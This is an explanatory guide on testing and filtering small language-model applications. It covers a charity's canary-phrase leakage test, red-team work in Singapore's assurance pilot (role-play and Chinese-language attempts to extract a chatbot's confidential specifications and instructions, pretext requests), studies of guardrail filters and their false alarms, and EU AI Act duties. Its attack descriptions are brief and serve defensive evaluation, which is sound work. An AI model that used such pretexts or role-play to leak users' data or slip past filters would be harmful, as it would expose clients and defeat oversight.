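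Suppose the public assistant searches a folder of housing guides, and some old case letters have ended up in it. The charity decides in advance that it won't launch the assistant if it reveals any client's details. The developer makes a test copy of the system and adds files for ten invented clients, each containing a unique made-up phrase. If one of these "canary phrases" appears in a reply, the assistant has almost certainly drawn on the file that contains it.

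The team then writes 100 requests, half in English and half in Polish. Most name an invented client, because IMDA recommends that most test requests be targeted. Some are direct, some build up over several messages, and some use a pretext, such as a landlord posing as the client's brother. The team adds 30 legitimate requests, such as questions about the charity's opening hours, because an assistant could otherwise pass the leak test by refusing everything.

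Simple pattern-matching software can find the canary phrases and anything formatted like a phone number. It would miss a reply describing "the mother of two on Mill Road who lost her job", so a person or a judge model has to read the replies too.

IMDA suggests recording both the leakage rate (the share of requests in which the application reveals sensitive data) and the compliance rate (the share in which it tries to help, even if it fails). An assistant that agrees to supply an address and then invents one has complied without leaking, so the leakage rate alone could make a weak model look safe.

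Suppose the assistant reveals a client's details in response to six of the 100 requests, five of them in Polish. It has failed the test. To find the cause, the developer can run the requests with and without the instruction to protect clients' details, to see how much the instruction helps, and check the search log to see whether case letters are reaching the model. If they are, rewording the instruction is a poor fix, since IMDA considers it most effective to remove sensitive data before the application can reach it. The charity should take the letters out of the folder and repeat the test with some new requests.

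### The pilot behind the guide

The leakage chapter draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. By May, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, they had matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be in use or intended for launch, and an outside firm had to test it. Twelve of the 17 applications served internal users.

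One firm, Vulcan, tested a chatbot that gave a manufacturer's employees technical information about its products. Vulcan tried, in both English and Chinese, to extract confidential specifications and the chatbot's instructions. IMDA reports that safeguards that passed in English could fail in Chinese, and that role-play was the most effective attack. Searching the company's documents made the chatbot's answers more relevant but also increased the amount of confidential information it could leak.

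CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks for scams and false claims, is the participant most like the charity. The British firm Advai first attacked it with prompts from public test sets, including 300 from one and 100 from another. Advai then wrote 386 prompts by hand, using tricks such as doctored content and scam-style wording. The public prompts gave a quick first impression, but IMDA describes the handwritten ones as essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

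At Changi General Hospital, the firm SoftServe tested software that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up. The lessons in the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) would suit many small teams. The software should cite the source text for each fact so that clinicians can check it more easily, and it can automatically send low-confidence cases to a person.

According to TechNode Global, the pilot's main conclusion was that risks depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, and that subject experts should take part throughout. Consistent with this, most participants built test sets for their particular application. The AI Verify Foundation found that 13 of the 17 cases used human reviewers and 14 used judge models. But the pilot didn't run generic and expert-written tests side by side on every application. CheckMate comes closest to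 this, but the guide's summary of that case gives no success rate for either set of prompts.

### From a pilot to accredited testers

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. An organisation applies, meets possible testers and negotiates its own terms with one of them. The two then have three months to finish the tests and write a public case study.

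The rules in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) make the sandbox less useful for a small charity. An application must add something new to the organisers' knowledge, so a second housing charity with much the same chatbot might not qualify. The organisers don't charge participants, though testers may. The organisers were working towards paying part of testers' fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. Participants receive no certificate, and their results stay confidential.

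A buyer without AI expertise also has trouble telling a good tester from a bad one, so the AI Verify Foundation announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the foundation accredited its first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation checks each firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing. The charity would therefore have to check that a firm's accreditation covers the test the charity needs.

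The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system a firm tests, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes. The foundation has accredited Resaro, which IMDA's guide lists as one of the foundation's premier members. This doesn't show that the decision was wrong, but to judge the scheme's independence, a buyer would need to know how the foundation handles such conflicts.

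Teams that test for themselves can use Moonshot, the foundation's free software, which IMDA has made the official platform for the guide's tests. When the guide appeared, Moonshot offered two of the ten benchmarks the guide recommended. Six more were in development, including all those on Singapore's facts, law and social sensitivities. One of the two available benchmarks, a set of prompt attacks, works by changing the application's instructions, so IMDA considers it unsuitable in its current form for testing a finished product. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for data leakage or bias, because those tests depend on the information the application holds and the decisions it makes.

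IMDA added a second guide in October 2026, for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. Under this guide, teams should examine both the result and the steps an agent takes, including which tools and data it used and whether it stayed within its permissions. A charity whose assistant can send email would need this guide too.

### Litmus and Sentinel

GovTech also runs shared services for government agencies. Litmus tests applications, and Sentinel supplies runtime filters. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) advises agencies to test with Litmus and apply Sentinel before launch. GovTech has trained a filter model, LionGuard 2, on English, Singlish (Singapore's local form of English), Chinese and Malay, and partly on Tamil.

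Litmus grew out of the test of two public chatbots in *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 paper in which GovTech's staff explain how to list the risks for a particular organisation. A team starts from published lists and relevant laws, considers how each risk could arise in its own product, and checks the result with legal, technical and product staff. A maker of aircraft parts may care little about hateful text but a great deal about wrong technical answers, while the maker of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. The staff advise splitting a risk into finer categories only if each would need a different response.

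GovTech's own list has three main categories. Undesirable content can distress users, political content can make the civil service look biased, and specialised advice can harm people who trust a government chatbot on medical, legal or financial questions. Teams can leave out tests that conflict with a product's purpose, so a team building a chatbot that teaches biology can skip the medical tests.

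This division of work shows how a central team can help developers who lack safety skills. The developer connects the finished application through a single interface, while the central team supplies and updates the prompts and maintains the software that grades the replies. The developer can then use the scores for each category to find the weakest area. The agency still has to decide which risks apply, read the failures and judge whether they are tolerable.

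Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. According to IMDA, GovTech accepts some failures because most users are well-meaning and no application can resist every clever attack. Like Bloom's elicitation rate, the 5% does not estimate how often ordinary users would get a bad answer. Even one failure on a high-stakes subject requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

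*Measuring What Matters* adds that a poor score doesn't necessarily rule out an application that has other protections, such as a login, and that the scores don't measure whether an application is useful.

The tenants' charity can't use Litmus, which serves only government agencies, and the standard tests would suit it badly. The charity's purpose is to give legal advice, so it would have to leave out the tests that treat legal advice as a fault. It would also need a test of whether the advice is correct, which only someone who knows housing law could write. A shared service can test for vulnerability to attacks and for offensive content, which are much the same for every chatbot, leaving the housing adviser more time to check answers about notice periods.

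A shared filter run as a central service, like Sentinel, would raise the same privacy problem as a hosted judge if it ran on someone else's computers, because it would have to process tenants' real messages. The charity would do better with a filter it could download and run on its own server.

### Who takes part, and what has changed

The AI Verify Foundation had helped to test 30 applications, from 14 sectors and 12 places, by May 2026, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total equals the pilot's 17 plus the 13 in the latest group, so the Sandbox apparently added only 13 in its first ten months. That is respectable for such detailed work, but very small compared with the number of organisations that build on language models.

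The official accounts don't give the share of participants that are small firms. Small teams can benefit from the guidance, as CheckMate and CREX did, although CREX, a start-up that reports hotels' carbon emissions, got its help through a programme run by Meta. At least seven of the 13 organisations in the latest group are large companies or public institutions, including a hospital, a university and a property developer.

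The accounts don't give prices either. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* mentions "hundreds of hours", which is the only indication of effort. If that means several hundred across the whole pilot, each application took a few dozen hours, fewer than the 71 in the charity's test budget. But specialists charge more than $40 an hour. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, a testing firm in the pilot, complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organisations without AI expertise or large security budgets.

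The evidence that testing improved products comes mainly from participants' accounts. GovTech's staff write that their tests exposed problems early enough for both chatbot teams to fix them before release. CREX says it now assesses risks throughout development. Vulcan advised the manufacturer to mask sensitive information and check who could open each document, but IMDA's summary doesn't record whether the manufacturer did so. None of these accounts compares failure rates before and after a fix.

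The Sandbox's confidentiality partly explains the gap. Companies are more willing to let outsiders look for faults if nobody publishes the scores, but then the public can't tell whether the programme works. The organisers could keep names secret and still publish how many applications failed at first, how many passed after changes and what each test cost.

### Could other countries copy it?

Much of Singapore's material is free, so a school in Kenya can download the guide and Moonshot and read the case studies. Testing firms can also work across borders, as Advai did from Britain for CheckMate. Singapore is trying to turn its methods into an international standard, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. A shared standard could make results from different testers easier to compare.

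The local content is harder to copy. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) argues that rich countries have developed most AI assurance for their own use, with tests that reflect the risks and values common there. At a conference session summarised in Digital Watch Observatory's *Ensuring Safe AI*, Vukosi Marivate warned that language diversity and limited local capacity in the Global South call for methods that people there understand and support.

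The pilot supports this concern. If safeguards can fail in Chinese after passing in English, a team can't assume that they work in Swahili, for which test sets and good judge models are probably scarcer. For a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, the client had to supply starting prompts on religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. Human experts reviewed the high-risk replies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025).

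A country without an agency like IMDA would therefore need someone, not necessarily a government, to maintain local test sets and pay the experts who write them. For example, a national federation of housing charities could employ one developer and one housing lawyer, collect cases from its members, and send them an updated test whenever the law changed. If 40 charities shared the writing of 300 ordinary cases, each would write seven or eight. At the five minutes per case assumed earlier, this would take each charity less than an hour. Each charity would still have to run the cases on its own build and read the answers.

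## Filters around a local model: a humanitarian use case

A charity without the time to test everything can still put a runtime filter around its model to check incoming messages, outgoing answers or both. A filter can block text, log it or send it to a person. The simplest filters search for forbidden phrases. Most newer ones are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and some apply a policy that the team writes in ordinary sentences.

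For a small team, the main attraction is that the filter is separate from the model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the company Astroware AI about its own open filters, notes that a team can update, adjust and monitor a filter without changing the model. Compressing the model may weaken its refusals but doesn't change the filter. Running the filter on the charity's own server also avoids the privacy problem of a shared service like Singapore's Sentinel.

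### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose an advice service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

- Harmful messages flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless messages flagged: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998
- Share of flags that are right: 95/(95 + 1,998) = 4.5%, or about 1 in 22

The filter misses the other five harmful messages. It makes few mistakes on either kind of message, but most of its flags are wrong because harmful messages are so rare. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 98% of its flags would be right. A team therefore needs to know both error rates and roughly how rare harmful messages are in its own service.

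The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged messages. If they are blocked, nearly 2,000 people with harmless questions get no answer. If they go to a caseworker, reading all 2,093 takes 35 hours at a minute each. At the same rates, the tenants' charity, with 2,000 conversations a month of five messages each, would have about 209 flagged messages a month, or three and a half hours of reading.

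### Asylum questions in English and Farsi

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, tested whether filters give consistent results in two languages. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot or that officials might use to guide interviews, and paired each with a Farsi translation that a person had checked. One question is whether parents in Iran can send their child money in cryptocurrency, and which sanctions rules exempt education.

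Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered all 60 prompts. Three filters then scored each of the 180 answers twice, once against a policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi.

The policy used the six criteria in Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), a collection of chatbot answers rated by native speakers. Among other things, an answer had to take account of detention risks, acknowledge that rules vary by region, and recommend a professional on medical or legal matters. A general safety policy would miss some of the dangers in humanitarian work. For example, advice to contact the home country's embassy sounds helpful but could expose a political asylum seeker to arrest.

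One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, also scored the answers to provide a standard for comparison. The point differences in the table are averages for each model and language. For the first two filters, a result counts as changed if it shifted by at least two points.

| Filter | Scale | Compared with the human scores | Results that changed with the policy's language |
|---|---|---|---|
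| FlowJudge | 1 to 5 | 0.36 to 1.18 points higher | 3 of 180 |
| Glider | 0 to 4 | 0.49 to 1.79 points lower | 78 of 180 |
| GPT-5-nano | Pass or fail | Failed 29 answers under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one; the human failed 7 | 27 of 180 |

The researchers suspect that FlowJudge looks the most consistent only because it gives nearly everything a high score. Its scores under the English policy support this. The human rated Mistral Small's answers lower in Farsi (3.55) than in English (4.10), while FlowJudge rated them higher in Farsi (4.65) than in English (4.20). GPT-4o's answers showed the same reversal. A charity that relied on FlowJudge would have concluded that its Farsi speakers were getting better service than its English speakers.

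Glider's scores were usually closer to the human's when the policy was in English, even for Farsi answers. This held for five of the six combinations of model and answer language. A team could therefore try an English policy first, whatever language its users write in, and check the results with someone who speaks both languages.

The filters' explanations were also unreliable. One explanation from Glider cited the misuse of names that appeared nowhere in the answer. One from FlowJudge wrongly stated that an answer discouraged medical help. Another described the user as Syrian, although the question mentioned no nationality. Such errors were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. A caseworker who read only the explanation could easily be misled.

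None of the three filters could look anything up. When asked how many days an Iranian in Milan had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim, the models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers didn't always match. FlowJudge still described one answer as factual and fully compliant.

*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a June 2026 conference session where Mozilla.ai tried giving filters web search. Thirty-five participants compared filters with and without search, and 90% of the verdicts agreed. In one case, search exposed a factual error and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline. The benefit depended on the judging model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run and GPT-5-nano only 0.2. Web search would also send details of a private conversation outside the building. A charity could avoid that by having the filter search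 the charity's own legal guides instead.

This is a small study with one human rater. The researchers ran FlowJudge and Glider only once, so some of the changes in Glider's scores may be random variation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are available only as hosted services. Mistral Small can run locally, but it has roughly 24 billion parameters, far above the 10-billion limit for a small language model. A smaller model's Farsi could be worse.

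### Languages with less training data

Other researchers have found larger problems in languages with less training text. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on prompts in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. It measured F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or less. A coin toss would score about 50%, because the test had about as many safe prompts as unsafe ones.

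Larger filters didn't always perform better. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion one. Training data seems to matter more than size, because small filters that Azime and colleagues trained on their own examples performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

A good English score is therefore weak evidence about other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another test in African languages, every family of filters scored highest in English, with a top score of 98.56. False alarms can be as serious as missed harm. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a moderation classifier flagged 39% to 62% of harmless comparison cases in every language tested and missed 19% to 54% of harmful ones.

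Models' own refusals don't follow such a simple pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 configurations of hosted models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. A team can't predict from the language alone whether the model or the filter will be weaker.

An organisation that serves refugees should therefore measure both error rates separately in each language, with native speakers marking the results. If no filter works in Pashto, passing Pashto conversations to a Pashto speaker is safer than relying on a filter. Taraaz's dataset covers Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, and is free for non-commercial research. Its licence forbids using it to remove human interpreters from asylum interviews and other critical work.

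### LiteLMGuard: a small filter on the phone

A filter that is itself a language model can be slow on ordinary hardware. Hewitt, Al Tamimi and colleagues, in *A Health-Focused Risk Taxonomy for AI*, ran six filters with 1 to 9 billion parameters on a laptop processor. The fastest averaged 2 seconds per check and the slowest 63 seconds.

They also worked with hospital staff to list risks, such as bad medical advice and failure to support a distressed patient. Five of the six filters recognised at most two of the eight prompts that involved these risks. The sixth, an 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian, recognised six but averaged 34 seconds a check across the whole test. Eight prompts are far too few for a firm ranking, and every prompt was harmful, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

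*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) avoided the delay with a much smaller filter. It has about 15 million parameters and only decides whether the model should answer a prompt. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 2,440 training and test prompts, half answerable and half not, across 61 categories of harm. On three Android phones, the filter took about 135 milliseconds per prompt and needed no connection to a server.

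The researchers put the filter in front of seven small models and sent harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. The filter cut unsafe answers by at least 87% on average and classified 94% of the prompts correctly. These prompts were all harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The only evidence on false alarms comes from held-out prompts in the researchers' own dataset, where the filter wrongly rejected at most 2.9% of the answerable ones. A single model wrote those prompts, and real messages will be more varied.

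LiteLMGuard also checks only the prompt. A harmless question that gets a dangerous answer passes straight through.

### SAFESHIELD: four decisions and a log

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, combined existing kinds of filter around Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Their system makes four decisions about each request:

1. **Admission:** Phrase rules and a small classifier decide whether to accept the message.
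2. **Routing:** The system works out what the user wants and chooses how to handle it. A message that suggests self-harm, for example, gets special instructions.
3. **Evidence:** A search looks for relevant passages in the organisation's documents and passes them to the model only if the match is good enough.
4. **Release:** Output checks look for harmful content, compare several versions of the answer for consistency, and test whether the retrieved passages support it.

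The system logs every decision and the reason for it, so a developer can see whether a bad answer got through because of the search, the filter or something else.

On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked 88% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-4B on its own blocked 69% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. The filters therefore caught many more harmful prompts but raised seven times as many false alarms. At SAFESHIELD's rates, the 100,000 messages in the earlier example would produce 88 correct blocks and nearly 10,500 wrong ones, so only about one block in 120 would be correct. Many everyday messages are easier to classify than test prompts, so the real result may be better, but a team should check this before it lets such a system refuse people automatically.

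The most useful experiments tested how the parts work together. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the retrieved passages from the release check, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mainly because the system blocked many more answers. An output filter for the tenants' charity should therefore receive the housing guides the model used as well as the finished letter.

The input check also cut the average time per request from 4 seconds to 0.3 on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, because it stopped most of them before the model wrote anything. Ordinary questions go through more of the steps, so the 0.3-second figure is a poor guide to how long a tenant would wait.

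### HARISSA: a model that checks its own answers

A harmful-content filter won't catch a wrong notice period. HARISSA, the self-checking method mentioned earlier, looks for wrong answers. It makes two estimates of the probability that an answer is correct, one before the model starts writing and one at the end of the answer.

Alkiek and colleagues choose the system's cut-offs by minimising a total cost:

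*R* = *E* + *λT* + *μD*

*E* is the share of questions that get a wrong answer, *T* the average time in seconds and *D* the share referred to a person. The team sets *λ* and *μ*, which measure how bad a second's delay and a referral are relative to one wrong answer. If the charity thinks one wrong answer is as bad as ten referrals, *μ* is 0.1, and it should refer any question where the final answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

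The system referred 8.7% of the medical exam questions to a person, including 32% of those the model would have got wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the model alone would have answered about 143 incorrectly. The system referred 87 questions, of which the model had about 46 wrong and 41 right, and still delivered about 97 wrong answers. Roughly half of its referrals were justified, compared with 1 in 22 in the earlier example, partly because wrong answers are much more common than harmful messages.

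The check after the answer worked better than the one before it. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, it gave the right one the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the check before the answer. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to free-form letters.

### What a filter adds, and how to test it

A filter helps most when its mistakes differ from the model's. If a model complies with 18 of 100 harmful requests and a separate filter catches 95% of those, about one gets through. The real number is likely to be higher, because requests that are hard for the model to recognise as harmful are often hard for the filter too. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that adding SAFESHIELD cut the share of successful harmful requests on HarmBench from 15.75% to 0.25%.

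This makes a downloaded filter worthwhile for a public chatbot, even one built by a team that can do little else. It costs nothing per message beyond computing time, and the team can tighten or relax it in minutes. But the filter is another component to test, and its mistakes do the most harm to people whose ordinary questions resemble harmful ones. A tenant who describes a violent partner or a landlord's threats uses many of the same words as someone making a threat.

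The charity can reuse its existing test cases. It would first run the filter on the 300 ordinary cases, recording flags without blocking anything. If the filter flags six, the estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. The charity would then run the filter on the harmful requests from its difficult cases. If the filter catches 38 of 40, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 83% to 99%. A caseworker should read every flagged message and note its language, since six false alarms would be much more worrying if they were all in Polish than if they were spread evenly across languages.

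The charity should also time the filter on its own server and repeat the test whenever it changes the filter or its policy. It could block only the clearest abuse automatically and send everything else the filter flags to a caseworker. If a tenant mentions suicide, the application should show a crisis line at once and alert a person, because an automatic refusal could leave the tenant without help.

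## Who must test under European law

The EU's AI Act makes testing compulsory for some organisations, depending mainly on what they use a model for. No law required the tenants' charity to write its 300 test cases. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its strictest duties.

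### Model makers, system builders and deployers

The Act divides duties among three roles. The provider of a general-purpose model develops a model that can do many kinds of tasks and releases it under its own name. The provider of an AI system builds a finished application, often on someone else's model, and sells it or puts it to use. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A firm that downloads a model and builds a tool for its own staff is both the system's provider and its deployer.

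The current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and what it found, but Article 53 sets no minimum amount of testing. Only providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find.

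The provider of a high-risk system has much heavier duties. Under Article 9 of the Act, it must test the system before use against measures and thresholds it has set in advance, much as Singapore's voluntary guide recommends. It also needs technical documentation, automatic logs, a way for people to oversee the system and a quality management system. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider checks its own compliance. According to the Omnibus, only biometric systems on that list currently involve an outside assessment body.

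According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

| Role | Main duties | Must it test for safety? |
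|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Only if the model has systemic risk |
| Provider of an ordinary chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | No |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight | Yes, before use |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversight, monitoring, incident reports | No, but it must watch for problems in use |

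### What an open-source licence changes

A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify for the exemption, it must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

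Many "open" models may not qualify for the open-source exemption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the licence can't forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, and the provider can't charge for access. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama models probably don't qualify. If they don't, Meta would owe documentation to firms that build on them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.2.

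A separate exemption covers finished systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. A public chatbot is subject to transparency duties, so its builder can't avoid them by releasing it under an open-source licence.

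### Two thresholds based on computation

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of 1-billion-parameter models trained on a large amount of data.

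The threshold is only an indication. A model above it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding either, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A standard formula estimates the computation:

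operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Task | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Train a 3-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens | 6 × 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
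| Fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 6 × 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Only the larger model exceeds the threshold. The formula can give too low a figure for a small model derived from a larger one, because some of the computation used to make the larger model may also count.

Under the second threshold, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a third is 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 300,000 times as many as the fine-tuning took. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the developer would need to train on a third of the original's training tokens, or 3 trillion, to reach the threshold.

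Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives a threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for when the modifier doesn't know the original computation and can't estimate it. That is about 185,000 times what the fine-tuning took. A modifier that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

The Commission set the second threshold high on purpose. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson points out that many European businesses modify existing models and argues that they shouldn't take on all of a model provider's duties for a small modification. That is reasonable for paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a modification is safe, since a short round of fine-tuning on harmless data can remove many of a model's refusals. Compression involves almost no training, so someone who publishes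 a 4-bit build doesn't become a model provider.

Small models are also far below the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, which is 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. A 10-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach it. The maker of a small model has no duty under the Act to test it for safety unless the Commission designates that model as a systemic risk.

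California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 600 times as many as it took to train the 3-billion-parameter model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company that ranks job applicants with a small model has no duties under this law, even if its system causes harm.

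### A shop and a recruiter use the same model

Suppose a shop and a recruitment firm download the same build of the 3-billion-parameter model. The shop makes an assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns, and the recruitment firm makes a tool that ranks job applicants.

The Act doesn't require the shop to check whether the assistant gives the right returns policy. The shop does have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The shop may also need to mark the assistant's text as AI-generated in a way software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add this marking. Like the recruiter, the shop must take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus removed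 the duty to ensure that they reach a sufficient level.

The recruiter's tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a nearly identical example, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and ranks them. The tool remains high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a main basis for their decisions. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* makes the same point about the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement doesn't by itself change a system's classification. The draft guidelines are dated 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

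The recruiter therefore has to test the finished tool, including the compressed build and any fine-tuning. This is the only point where the Act's testing duty covers those changes. For example, the recruiter might take 300 past applications, alter only the name or the mention of a disability, and count how often the ranking changes. It would have to decide in advance how many ranking changes are acceptable.

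The Act bases these duties on use because the harm from an error depends on what the system is used for. If the shop's assistant misreads a question, the customer may have to ask again, but if the ranking tool misreads a CV, the applicant may miss out on a job without learning why. The tool may also repeat the mistake for every applicant with a similar history. A small model is more likely than a large one to misread a CV, so exempting small models would remove protection where errors are more common.

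The recruiter could avoid most of the duties by giving the model a narrower job. The Commission's examples of exempt tools include those that schedule interviews, acknowledge applications or put information from CVs into a searchable database. The recruiter would still need to document why it considers the tool exempt and register it in an EU database. It couldn't use the exemption if the tool profiled applicants, for instance by giving each one a risk score.

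The shop could also become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code, for example if its manager pasted 80 applications for Christmas jobs into the help assistant and asked for the best ten. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes an existing system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. If the shop had bought the assistant, the seller would have to give it documentation, information about known faults and access for testing. The seller can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

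Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, so that the provider gets the information it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The recruiter could therefore demand an agreement from the maker of the 3-billion-parameter model, but probably not from the maker of the 1-billion-parameter one. People download these models without contacting the maker, and a large AI company is unlikely to negotiate with each of them. But the Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines, which gives makers some reason to publish standard terms.

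The high-risk list doesn't cover every system that could cause serious harm. It includes systems that help courts apply the law or help public authorities decide who gets benefits, but apparently not a charity's housing advice. A tenant could lose their home because a system that nobody had a duty to test gave the wrong notice period. The clinic's assistant is harder to classify. If the clinic intends it to help with diagnosis or treatment, it may count as a medical device, and many medical devices that use AI are high-risk.

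### Later deadlines and simpler paperwork

The recruiter doesn't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply to its tool from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU said it moved the dates mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

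A system already in use before its deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption particularly suits local models because their owners decide when to replace them. The recruiter could put an untested tool into service in November 2027 and run it for years. Replacing the model with a safer one might count as a significant change, which would give the recruiter a legal reason to keep the old one.

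Small and medium-sized firms, which in EU terms have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover, get several kinds of relief:

- They can provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce.
- They can use a simpler quality management system, unless they are linked to other companies. Previously only firms with fewer than ten staff could do this.
- They get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where authorities help companies test new systems. Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027.
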